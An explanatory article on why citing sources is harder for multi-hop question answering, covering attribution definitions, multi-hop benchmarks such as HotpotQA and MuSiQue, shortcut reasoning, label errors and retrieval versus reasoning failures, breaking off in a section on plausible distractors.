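# Why attribution is harder for multi-hop question answering than for single-hop or knowledge-graph questions

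## What does it mean to attribute an answer, and what is a multi-hop question?

In automatic question answering, attribution means showing that identified sources support an answer. A chat assistant does this when it follows a sentence with a link to its source. The practice spread because large language models, the programs that write these answers, can produce fluent statements that no source supports, and a reader given no sources must either trust the answer or look it up. Many systems therefore retrieve documents first and have the model write from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model then cites the documents it used so that the reader can check the answer.

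An answer is quick to check when one page states all of it. Many questions, called multi-hop questions, have no such page because their answers follow only from facts in two or more documents. A hop is one reasoning step that takes a fact from a source and either passes the result to the next step or combines it with another fact. Multi-hop questions are difficult at every stage, from finding the answer to verifying the citations, and much of the difficulty comes from what it means for a source to support a statement.

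### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the definition that later work mostly builds on. A statement *s* is attributable to a set of sources *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm, with some chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". *P* consists of one or more parts of a larger collection, such as a few paragraphs of Wikipedia, and the reader may reason across them, for example by doing arithmetic.

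One of their examples is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source paragraph gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release month, November 1968, but not his age. A reader can subtract one from the other to get 25, so the statement counts as attributable to the paragraph.

"He was 25 years old" would not pass the test, because nobody can tell which sources support it without knowing who "he" is. The test therefore applies to the full meaning of an answer in its context. If the answer is short, such as a date, the sources have to support the whole statement that the question and answer make together.

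Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply the test strictly and to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys. This is hard because readers may not notice when they supply a fact themselves. Suppose a source lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement to check is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader will accept the statement only if they already know that these three films make up the trilogy.

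### Support, truth and cause

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left factual accuracy out of the test, so a false statement is attributable if the source makes the same mistake. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem with GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs its answers with verbatim quotations. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, they warned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be untrue.

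An answer can also be correct when the cited document does not support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany but cites a document about Berlin's night-life.

If the system instead cites a document that states that Berlin is the capital, the document fully supports the answer. But the model may have generated the answer from its training and then picked a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They call a citation "faithful" only if its document both supports the statement and helped cause the model to produce it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful.

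Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the two notions corroborative and contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution compares the content of a source with the content of a statement. Contributive attribution measures how much a source influenced the model, which they define by comparison with the same model trained without that source. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. If removing one training document would change the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometers", that document contributed to it. If the answer would only change to 3,475,000 meters, the document did not contribute, at least under the version of the measure that compares meaning. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, note that other researchers apply the contributive idea to documents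 in the model's prompt by removing a document and measuring how the output probabilities change.

Corroborative attribution concerns whether the cited documents are enough to establish the answer. This depends only on the documents and the answer, not on what happened inside the model, so the same citations would work if another model had written the same sentence. Citations normally serve this purpose, and "attribution" without an adjective means corroborative attribution.

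### Single-hop, chain and intersection questions

A single-hop question can be answered from a single passage. For example, any passage that names Germany's capital is enough to answer "What is the capital of Germany?"

A chain question is a multi-hop question in which the answer to one step is needed to pose the next. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a large collection of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, gives the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. The reader has to find out that this is Thom Yorke before looking up his birthday. Yorke is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that links two steps. His name appears in neither the question nor the answer, which is common for bridge entities and causes considerable trouble. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) combines single-hop questions into chains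 of two to four hops, chosen so that one step critically relies on information from another.

Intersection questions combine or compare facts that a reader can find separately. "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" takes two independent look-ups, as does asking for the time between two events. But a question can name two things and need only one look-up. As Yang and colleagues point out, "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" mentions both bands, but the article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer it. So the number of hops depends partly on how the available passages divide up the facts, and the wording of a question is an unreliable guide to it.

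The vocabulary varies between papers. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, call chain reasoning "concatenation". Buchmann and Gurevych use "multi-hop" only for chains and treat intersection as a separate type. Yang and colleagues use "intersection" for questions that describe one entity by several properties.

Some systems answer from a knowledge graph instead of from text. A knowledge graph is a database of entities and the relations between them, stored as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Kinshasa, capital of, DR Congo). *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, reports that systems citing graphs as evidence cite individual triples. The steps of a chain question then correspond to separate, labelled items in the database, which is a large part of why support is easier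 to show with a graph than with text.

### A coup in Kinshasa

In an example from Buchmann and Gurevych, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo, and a web search returns several numbered documents. According to Document 2, the capital is Kinshasa, and according to Document 4, there was a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. The answer is therefore 28 March 2004. This is a chain question, and Kinshasa is the bridge entity.

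The statement that needs support is that a coup took place *in the capital of the DR Congo* on 28 March 2004. Document 4 contains the whole answer, word for word, so anyone who scans the documents for a date will stop there. However, it places the coup in Kinshasa without identifying Kinshasa as the capital. Document 2 supplies only the name of the capital, so the full statement needs both documents. This is joint support, where an evidence set (all the passages cited for one statement) entails the statement although no member of the set does so alone.

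A citation is mainly for readers who cannot fill in a missing fact themselves. Document 4 is enough for the many people who already know the capital of the DR Congo, but most bridge facts are more obscure than a capital city. For example, a question in *ConRAG* (2026) asks what currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died. A page on a country's currency answers this only for readers who already know where Giles died, and few do.

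### One answer, one passage

*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) defined the task under that name. A system takes a question *x* and returns a pair (*a*, *c*), where *a* is the answer text and *c* points to one unit of a fixed collection. Because *c* is a single unit, the format cannot represent an answer that several units support only jointly. In the experiments, the units were Wikipedia paragraphs and the questions were real Google queries from the Natural Questions dataset. Five raters judged whether the paragraph fully supported the answer, and the majority decided. The best system scored 71.4% on 1,000 questions. GopherCite had used much the same format a few months earlier, with a template of one claim, one document title and one quotation.

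This was a sensible place to start, because one passage is enough for a single-hop question and a single paragraph is easy to rate. Bohnet and colleagues list statements that may need several sources among the complications of moving to more general text. Their working hypothesis is that progress on the simple task will carry over.

This approach does not carry over to the Kinshasa question, because the pair can include only document 2 or document 4, and neither passes the strict test alone. A system that found both documents and reasoned correctly from them therefore gets the same mark as one that guessed the date and cited a random page. GopherCite's instructions told raters to count an answer as unsupported if they needed "any extra information to be convinced". A lenient rater who knows the capital might accept document 4, but then the score depends on what the rater already knows.

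Post-hoc attribution means finding citations for an answer after writing it. Bohnet and colleagues tested one such system, in which the model writes an answer, a search fetches fifty passages, and the system returns a passage that contains the answer string. On the Kinshasa question, this rule would select document 4 and could not select document 2, which does not contain the date. A single passage could support the whole answer only if it stated both facts, and the collection may not contain such a passage.

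Within a year, the format had changed to allow several citations per statement. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, let each statement cite a list of passages, up to three in practice, and tested whether the passages joined together support it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, included a set of citations for each statement in their definition of the task. Of the studies that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, 64% allow several citations for one claim.

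Allowing several citations helps, but they can support an answer in quite different ways. If two passages each name Berlin as the capital of Germany, either is enough and the other only adds reassurance, whereas the Kinshasa answer needs both of its documents. Some formal treatments miss this difference. Worledge and colleagues score each source against the statement separately, so neither Kinshasa document would count as an attribution for the full answer. They do allow a writer to split a sentence into clauses and give a source for each, but an answer that is only a date can't be split unless the system also writes out the step through Kinshasa.

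### Answering, citing and checking

The example creates three tasks, and a system can do well at one and badly at another. To answer the question, it has to find documents 2 and 4, take the name Kinshasa from document 2, and look it up in document 4. Buchmann and Gurevych give "1960" as an example of a wrong answer. No combination of the documents supports it, so changing the citations wouldn't help. They call this a response failure.

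To attribute its answer, the system has to cite both documents. Suppose it gives the right date and cites documents 3 and 4. The answer is correct but the evidence is incomplete, which Buchmann and Gurevych call a citation failure. The user then has to search for the missing fact or discard a correct answer. Most earlier evaluations did not separate citation failures from wrong answers. A system with the wrong date has to go back to the documents, while one with the right date needs only one more citation.

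Attributions are checked by the user or by an attribution judge, a model that decides whether cited evidence supports a statement. For a single-hop question, the checker can often stop after finding the answer in the cited passage. Doing that here would mislead the checker, because Documents 3 and 4 both contain the date. To reject them, the checker has to notice that neither states a necessary fact, which many readers could supply without thinking.

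## Do the benchmarks really require several documents?

To check whether a system has cited every document an answer needs, a researcher must already know which documents those are. Three standard benchmarks, or collections of questions, provide this information: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Each question comes with an answer, some paragraphs to read, and labels marking the evidence, which researchers call "gold". They can score a system by comparing its citations with the gold evidence. The score is misleading if one paragraph was enough to answer the question, or if the labels omit a paragraph that would have served just as well.

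### Two linked paragraphs in HotpotQA

Yang and colleagues paid crowd workers to write questions so that no database would shape them. In pilot studies they gave workers arbitrary paragraphs, which failed because most sets of paragraphs have no sensible question connecting them. They then took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and paired two articles if the first linked to the second. The subject of the second article usually works as a bridge entity. About a quarter of the time, they instead drew two articles from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and asked for a comparison. The worker wrote a question about both paragraphs and marked the supporting facts, which are the sentences that determine the answer. This produced 112,779 questions.

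One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album *Apple*. According to the gold paragraph on Mother Love Bone, its frontman, Andrew Wood, died days before the scheduled release. The other gold paragraph, on the album *Return to Olympus*, identifies Wood as the lead singer of Malfunkshun, the answer. The worker marked five supporting sentences across the two paragraphs. One only introduces Mother Love Bone as a rock band formed in Seattle in 1987, and another careful worker might have left it out.

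Workers disagree about which sentences support an answer. Yang and colleagues had at least three more people redo each of 1,000 questions, then compared the original worker's response with the closest new one. The answers agreed well, with an F1 of 91.4 out of 100, a score that combines precision and recall and here gives partial credit for overlapping words. But the answer and the full set of supporting sentences both matched exactly on only 52.3% of questions.

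In the usual test, a system reads the two gold paragraphs and eight distractors that a keyword search returned for the question. In a harder version, the system searches the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Evidence precision is the share of the system's chosen sentences that are gold, and evidence recall is the share of gold sentences that it chose. Yang and colleagues also multiply answer precision by evidence precision, and answer recall by evidence recall, to get joint precision and joint recall. A perfect answer with half the gold sentences therefore has a joint recall of 0.5.

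The HotpotQA team knew that some workers had written single-hop questions. After sampling the busiest workers' questions, they moved 18,089 mostly single-hop questions into an "easy" part of the training data. They took the test questions from those their own model could not answer confidently. Even so, when they classified 100 development and test questions by hand, they judged that about 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs and 2% had no answer in the text.

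### Reasoning paths in 2WikiMultiHopQA

Xanh Ho and colleagues released 2WikiMultiHopQA in 2020. They generated its questions, which take two or four hops, from a limited set of hand-written rules. Each question comes with ten paragraphs.

The main addition is a record of the reasoning path, written as triples. For a question about where a film's director was born, the path would be (film, director, person) followed by (person, place of birth, city). Gold sentences show where the evidence is, and the path also shows what each step contributes. Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026) note in *XHotpotQA*, a multilingual version of HotpotQA, that this allows the answer, the supporting text and the path to be evaluated together. According to Trivedi and colleagues, however, questions made from so few rules are easy for large language models.

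### Answering without connecting the facts

Two 2019 papers cast doubt on whether HotpotQA tests multi-hop reasoning: *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, by Sewon Min and colleagues, and *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, by Jifan Chen and Greg Durrett. Both showed that a model could find many of the answers while reading each paragraph or sentence separately, with no way to combine two documents.

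The question about Andrew Wood shows how this can happen. According to the paragraph on *Return to Olympus*, Malfunkshun's lead singer was "later of Mother Love Bone" and died in 1990. A model that reads only this paragraph can identify Malfunkshun as the former band of a Mother Love Bone member who died, which makes it the obvious guess even without the release date of *Apple*.

These papers proved that shortcuts exist, but testing a model built to take shortcuts reveals little about how often ordinary models take them. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) introduced a test for shortcuts that works on any model. In this behavior, called disconnected reasoning (DiRe), the model reaches the answer without using one fact to find or interpret the other. In the paper's example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. A sound reader finds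 the year, 1947, and looks for a country that became independent then. A model can skip the year if the paragraphs mention only one country gaining independence.

For a question with two gold facts, the model answers twice, once with the first fact deleted and once with the second deleted. The distractors stay in place. The tester keeps whichever answer the model gave with more confidence. If that answer is correct, the model reached it without seeing both facts together. To test evidence selection, the tester merges the two lists of supporting facts that the model picked out and checks whether the merged list is complete. There are 2^(*n*−1) − 1 ways to divide *n* facts into two groups, or seven for a four-hop question. The tester tries them all and counts a success if the model succeeds on any one.

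XLNet, a strong language model at the time, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but by this test only 17.5 of those points came from connecting the facts. A much simpler model from 2018 got roughly as many points that way, so most of the apparent progress between the two models came from better shortcuts.

Trivedi and colleagues also trained XLNet on the divided inputs to see how well a model could score using disconnected reasoning. It scored 59.8 on answers and 91.2 on identifying the gold paragraphs. A system can therefore identify both gold paragraphs without using either one to find the other, so citing both is weak evidence that it reasoned from one to the other.

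The test is unfair to models that already know one of the facts. If such a model correctly connects that fact to the other, it will still succeed when the fact is missing from the text, and the test will count its reasoning as disconnected.

### Building a MuSiQue question

Trivedi and colleagues, who also wrote the DiRe paper, designed MuSiQue to make shortcuts fail. They start by supposing that a model performs each step correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then completes a chain of *k* steps with probability at most *p*^*k*. If it can also answer the last step without the earlier ones, with probability *r*, that shortcut works equally well however long the chain is. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.7, following the chain is better on a two-hop question (0.81 against 0.7) but worse on a four-hop question (0.66 against 0.7). Adding hops therefore makes the shortcut more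 attractive unless something lowers *r*.

They built questions from the bottom up, starting with single-hop questions from five existing datasets. One of the results asks when Napoleon occupied a city that it describes only indirectly, as the place where a certain woman's mother died. The woman is the one who introduced the Louis XVI style at court. The question has four parts:

1. Who brought Louis XVI style to the court? Marie Antoinette.
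2. Who was Marie Antoinette's mother? Maria Theresa.
3. In what city did Maria Theresa die? Vienna.
4. When did Napoleon occupy Vienna? 1805.

Before joining single-hop questions into multi-hop ones, the researchers removed questions that five trained models all failed completely, since these were probably annotation errors. They also removed questions whose paragraphs were very short or very long. Small error rates matter because a four-hop question contains any errors in its four parts.

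Under the composition rule, two questions can be joined if the answer to the first is a named entity that appears in the second. The second answer must not appear in the first question, and the two questions must have different paragraphs. Questions 3 and 4 can be joined because "Vienna" answers one and appears in the other. Since two things can share a name, a pair qualified only if three automatic tools all matched both mentions to the same entity. People later checked the pairs and rejected only 8%.

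The next filter tests whether each link matters. For the last link, the researchers hide the word "Vienna" and ask a model when Napoleon occupied some unnamed place, giving it the right paragraph mixed with nine distractors. If the model still finds 1805, it didn't need to know about Vienna, and they discard the pair. They also discard a pair if a model can answer its first question without any paragraph. They kept 74.5% of the first questions but only 26.5% of the second ones, so most of the second questions could be answered without their link.

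The researchers joined the surviving pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four hops. To keep a model from relying on memorized pieces, they split the data so that no part of a training question, including its intermediate answers and paragraphs, recurs in a test question. Each question comes with twenty paragraphs. The distractors are gold paragraphs for other single-hop questions, so a model cannot spot the evidence by its style. Finally, crowd workers turned each set of parts into one English question.

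MuSiQue has 24,814 of these questions, about two-thirds of them two-hop. Its evidence labels give the single-hop question, answer and paragraph for every step. Each question also has an unanswerable version whose paragraphs lack the answer to one step. A model gets credit for a pair only if it identifies which version lacks the evidence.

### How far the scores fell

Trivedi and colleagues ran the same tests on all three benchmarks, using equal amounts of training data. The models are several years old, so the scores are useful for comparing the datasets but not for judging what AI can do now.

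| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with all paragraphs | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model with one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model with the paragraphs but no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model with the question but no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Disconnected reasoning (DiRe) | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The disconnected-reasoning score on HotpotQA is higher than the 59.8 in the earlier paper because the model was different. On MuSiQue, that score is 31 points lower than on HotpotQA, and the score from a single paragraph is about half as high. Both the filter and the careful split helped lower the MuSiQue scores. The single-paragraph score rose from 32.0 to 59.2 without the filter, and to 85.1 with an ordinary random split.

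Part of the fall, however, occurred because MuSiQue was harder for every model. The best model that could use all the paragraphs scored 49.8 on MuSiQue and 79.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Disconnected reasoning could reach 76% of the best score on MuSiQue, close to the 79% it could reach on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different training set-ups, but it suggests that MuSiQue reduced shortcuts and that they still matter.

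The model that was not given the question still picked out the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 67.6 on HotpotQA. This is the most worrying result for attribution, because a system could earn a high evidence score on these datasets just by learning what gold paragraphs tend to look like. The same model scored zero on MuSiQue, largely because of the distractors. When Trivedi and colleagues drew them from all of Wikipedia instead, the score rose to 66.4.

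### Deleting a gold document in 2026

MuSiQue's filters only guarantee that the older models used to filter it needed the text. Current models have learned far more facts in training. A model today may well have learned that Maria Theresa died in Vienna, and then it can complete the third step without any paragraph.

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max need the evidence for every step of a question. For each question that a model answered correctly with all the paragraphs, they deleted the gold evidence for one step at a time and counted how often the model then failed. The models usually still answered correctly. On average, a deletion made them fail 27.4% of the time on MuSiQue, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.6% on HotpotQA. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text made almost no difference, so the failures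 were due to the missing evidence.

To test what the models relied on, Tao and colleagues rebuilt MuSiQue questions with invented names and added rival chains. In their example, one question concerns a manuscript by Evan Hale's son, which is on display at Harbor Museum. The text also describes a manuscript by Hale's nephew at West Museum. A model can no longer answer by finding the only museum in the text, and has to identify which relative the question refers to.

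A test on 73 questions separated the effects of these changes. Deleting the gold evidence prevented a correct answer 23.3% of the time with the original questions, 57.9% with invented names and rewritten evidence, and 91.3% when the rival chains were added as well. Much of the first increase is probably because the model could no longer answer from memory, although rewriting the evidence may also have contributed. The second increase shows how often a model can guess the answer when the text offers only one plausible candidate.

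Across all 790 rebuilt questions the rate was 94.4%, and the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% correctly with the full text. So it is possible to write questions that need every document, at least with fictional facts and deliberate false trails, which real questions don't have.

### Enough to guess, or enough to support?

Supporting an answer can take more paragraphs than finding it, so most of these questions are not necessarily single-hop, nor their gold sets too large, just because a model can answer them with fewer paragraphs. The *Return to Olympus* paragraph is enough to guess Malfunkshun, but it does not establish that Wood was the member who died just before *Apple* came out. A reader who wants to check this needs the other paragraph too. Similarly, a model that remembers where Maria Theresa died can answer without the paragraph, but its readers may still need it.

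Tao and colleagues draw the same distinction. Evidence is conceptually necessary if removing it leaves no sufficient path to the answer in the remaining text, and behaviorally necessary for a model if the model fails without it. The deletion test and the DiRe test measure behavioral necessity, but attribution depends on conceptual necessity. Barati and colleagues accordingly count a question as strictly multi-hop only if it takes at least two dependent steps and the answer isn't entailed by any smaller part of the gold evidence that stops at an earlier step. A gold set for citations should similarly be a minimal supporting set, meaning that it supports the statement and stops doing so if any member is removed.

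Some gold sets fail this standard. Roughly 6% of sampled HotpotQA questions need only one paragraph but still have two gold paragraphs. A system that cites only the sufficient paragraph gets 50% paragraph recall, even though its citation is complete. It can raise its recall by also citing the other gold paragraph, which the reader does not need. Unnecessary gold sentences, like the one about Seattle, have the same effect on a smaller scale.

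More often, shortcuts affect how to interpret a correct answer. If a model could have guessed or remembered the answer, getting it right doesn't show that the model used the second document, and the model might not cite a document it didn't use.

### Errors and gaps in the labels

Some of the questions and answers are faulty. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave samples from fifteen benchmarks to several language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They found problems with up to 30% of examples in the three reading comprehension datasets, which include HotpotQA, though HotpotQA's own rate may be lower. Most of the problem questions had too many acceptable answers to list.

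Some MuSiQue questions are faulty because of how simpler questions were joined to make them. Tao and colleagues removed 7 of the 80 questions in one sample as defective. One asks for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father. The expected answer is Ahmad Shah Qajar, but Mahmoud Mirza is also a child of his father, and all nine models answered Mahmoud Mirza. Another asks which county borders Bancroft's county, but several do. Tao and colleagues hand-checked only the questions that at most two of the nine models had answered correctly, so they could have missed other defective questions.

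Questions with more hops may be more prone to this. For *MARCH* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous multi-hop questions, researchers had several language models label MuSiQue's training questions as ambiguous or clear. In random samples of 1,000 from each group, the ambiguous questions averaged 2.44 hops and the clear ones 2.07.

An ambiguous question can also make the evidence labels wrong, because a different reading may need different documents. Trivedi and colleagues found HotpotQA's sentence labels too noisy for their DiRe test, so the test uses the gold paragraphs instead. They also warn in the MuSiQue paper that labels of this kind may be incomplete.

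If the gold label omits a document that also supports the answer, citing that document lowers a system's score. Suppose the gold set is documents A and B, and document C states the same fact as B. A system that cites A and C gives the reader all the evidence needed, but its precision and recall are both 50%. This can happen even with ten or twenty fixed paragraphs if a distractor repeats a gold fact. It is much more likely when a system searches all of Wikipedia or the web, where many pages mention that Maria Theresa died in Vienna.

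The audits by Vendrow and colleagues and Tao and colleagues looked for bad questions and answers, not for missing evidence. The clearest count of missing evidence comes from FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. After a 2018 competition, volunteers read some of the evidence that the competing systems had submitted. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that they found 308 valid evidence sets missing from the labels of claims already marked as supported or refuted. Of these sets, 280 contained one sentence and 28 contained two or more. The volunteers concentrated on claims that many systems had got wrong, so this count can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole dataset. They also found enough evidence to support or refute 87 claims that the original annotators had marked as having too little.

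## Why are multi-hop questions harder to answer?

A system can fail the Kinshasa question in three ways. It can miss document 2 (a retrieval failure), find both documents but misread one (a single-step failure), or read both correctly but fail to join the facts and answer "Kinshasa" (a composition failure). Each failure needs a different fix and affects the citations differently.

### Finding a document that the question does not name

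Samadi and Rafiei (2023), in *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions*, give the example of asking when the actor who co-starred with Sidney Poitier in *Little Nikita* was born. A search on these words finds the article on the film, which names River Phoenix. The opening of Phoenix's article gives the year, 1970, but mentions neither Poitier nor the film. A system has little chance of finding Phoenix's article before it learns his name from the article on the film.

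Samadi and Rafiei use the term "retrieval paths" for the possible routes from a question *q* to its two documents, *c*₁ and *c*₂. *P*(*c*|*q*) is the probability of reaching document *c* from the question.

- In a chain, the system finds *c*₁ and uses it to find *c*₂. The probability of getting both is *P*(*c*₁|*q*) × *P*(*c*₂|*q*, *c*₁).
- If the question names both subjects, as in "Were Stanley Kubrick and Elio Petri from different countries?", the system can search for each separately. The probability is *P*(*c*₁|*q*) × *P*(*c*₂|*q*).
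- If the question shares distinctive words with both documents, and they share some with each other, the system can start with either document or look for both at once. The probability is that of the best route.

A system must retrieve 1/*P* documents on average to reach the one it needs. Suppose the chance of reaching Phoenix's article is 0.01 from the question alone and 0.5 once the system knows his name. Reading the film's article first then cuts the average from 100 to 2.

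Samadi and Rafiei estimated how common each path is in HotpotQA by linking texts that shared a term found in fewer than one in a thousand documents. About 20% of training questions had only the chain path, 14% only the separate searches, and 63% several paths. These shares depend on the cut-off, and a shared rare word doesn't guarantee a successful search. Still, most HotpotQA questions don't seem to require the hardest kind of retrieval.

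Ordinary search ranks each passage by how well it matches the question, which works badly for the second document of a chain. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering*, trained a small model to score how much a passage contributes to a whole line of reasoning. When ranking HotpotQA's ten paragraphs per question, keyword search placed 52% of the gold paragraphs in its top two, compared with 88% for the trained model. But the trained model takes only the question and one passage at a time as input, so it can't use another passage to identify the bridge entity. Some of its advantage may come from recognizing features typical of gold paragraphs, and Trivedi and colleagues showed that this is possible on HotpotQA.

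Another approach is to search in steps. *HyperProve*, a system by Nguyen Phu, Nguyen Quang and colleagues (2026), splits the question into sub-questions and includes each answer in the next search. The researchers compared it with a single search, using the same search model and the same language model, GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy, as judged by a language model, rose from 51.5% to 71.6% on MuSiQue and from 68.1% to 91.3% on HotpotQA. Part of the gain may come from answering smaller questions rather than from finding better documents.

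### How errors accumulate

If a system gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get four steps right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), as in the calculation behind MuSiQue's design. To get 90% of four-step questions right, it would need to get each step right about 97.4% of the time.

The steps in a real question are not independent. Failures often cluster, because a question about an obscure village may have several obscure steps. A wrong bridge entity also affects every later step, since the system looks up the right property of the wrong entity. Some errors still lead to the correct answer. A model asked which country the painter of the *Mona Lisa* came from will answer "Italy" even if it wrongly identifies the painter as Michelangelo.

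Multiplying the steps' success rates gives only a guide to how often all of them succeed, because their failures may not be independent. If each of four steps fails 10% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 34% if the failures are independent. It can be as low as 10% if the failures all fall on the same questions, and as high as 40% if they never coincide. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves, without assuming independence, that the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates plus the rate at which correct steps combine into a wrong answer.

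They also had models answer MuSiQue's sub-questions in order, inserting each answer into the next sub-question. On two-hop questions, the smallest model got the final answer right 45% of the time, and the largest 65%. Most errors arose at the last step, so assuming the same success rate at every step would describe these models poorly.

### Knowing both facts without joining them

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of questions for which a model answers both single-hop questions correctly but gets the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, without giving them documents to read, and found that the models often got the combined question wrong even when they knew both facts.

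Small models still often fail to combine facts they can recall separately. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with one to two billion parameters answered at least 19 of 20 single questions at each hop but only 11 to 14 of the 20 combined questions. When they failed, they typically stopped at the bridge entity, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Studies of models' internal activity, summarized in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), suggest this happens because a model may retrieve the bridge entity correctly in its early layers and then not use it in later ones.

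The gap between single-hop and multi-hop accuracy can overstate how much trouble models have joining facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model may answer a single-hop question correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. If it then gets the combined question wrong, it may have failed to recall the fact again, rather than to join two facts.

Larger models have become much better at multi-hop questions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. The two newer models achieved these scores with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, added before the answer.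 Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%, so the extra computation helped even though the filler contained no reasoning.

Most systems that cite sources avoid this restriction, because they have the documents in their context and can write down each step. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, measured how much the documents help on 1,186 chemistry questions with one to four hops. They gave eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, only the gold passages. Average accuracy was 69%, against 37% with no passages, so the models still got almost a third of the questions wrong when they had every document they needed and nothing else.

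Given the gold passages, GPT-4o scored 56% when it gave only a short answer and 78% when it first reasoned step by step. When it instead retrieved the evidence in stages, it scored 82%. Most of the apparent advantage of staged retrieval over gold passages therefore came from writing out the reasoning, at least for this model.

### Was the error in retrieval or in reasoning?

To repair a system, developers need to know which part failed. They usually check whether the retrieved text contains the correct answer. Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, applied this check to a system that turns documents into a knowledge graph and retrieves from both the graph and the text. They counted a wrong answer as a reasoning error if the retrieved material contained the correct answer, and as a retrieval error otherwise. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, 73%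 to 84% of errors on the three standard benchmarks were reasoning errors.

This check is too lenient for multi-hop questions. A system that retrieved only document 4 for the Kinshasa question would pass, because that document contains the date. Zarrinkia and colleagues also ran a stricter check, which requires the retrieved material to mention every entity needed to derive the answer. The share of MuSiQue questions that passed fell from 77% to 69%, and the share of the small model's errors that were reasoning errors fell to between 58% and 79%. Reasoning errors still outnumbered retrieval errors in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. Even the stricter check can miss retrieval failures, because a text can mention two entities without stating how they are related.

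Many of these "reasoning errors" were abstentions rather than wrong answers. On MuSiQue, the small model replied "I don't know" to 52% of questions. When the researchers told it to write the question as a database query and trace each part through the text, its abstentions fell to 21%, but its accuracy rose only from 24% to 29%. Wrong answers must therefore have roughly doubled, from 24% to 51% of all questions. The gain in accuracy doesn't justify the extra wrong answers in a system whose readers rely on its citations, because "I don't know" needs no source.

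### Plausible distractors

A second chain of facts that almost fits the question makes reasoning harder. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, built such chains for HotpotQA by changing one detail of a question. One question was how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. According to the gold paragraphs, it was the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which seats 3,677. The researchers changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two false paragraphs, one placing the playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena and the other giving that arena 4,500 seats.

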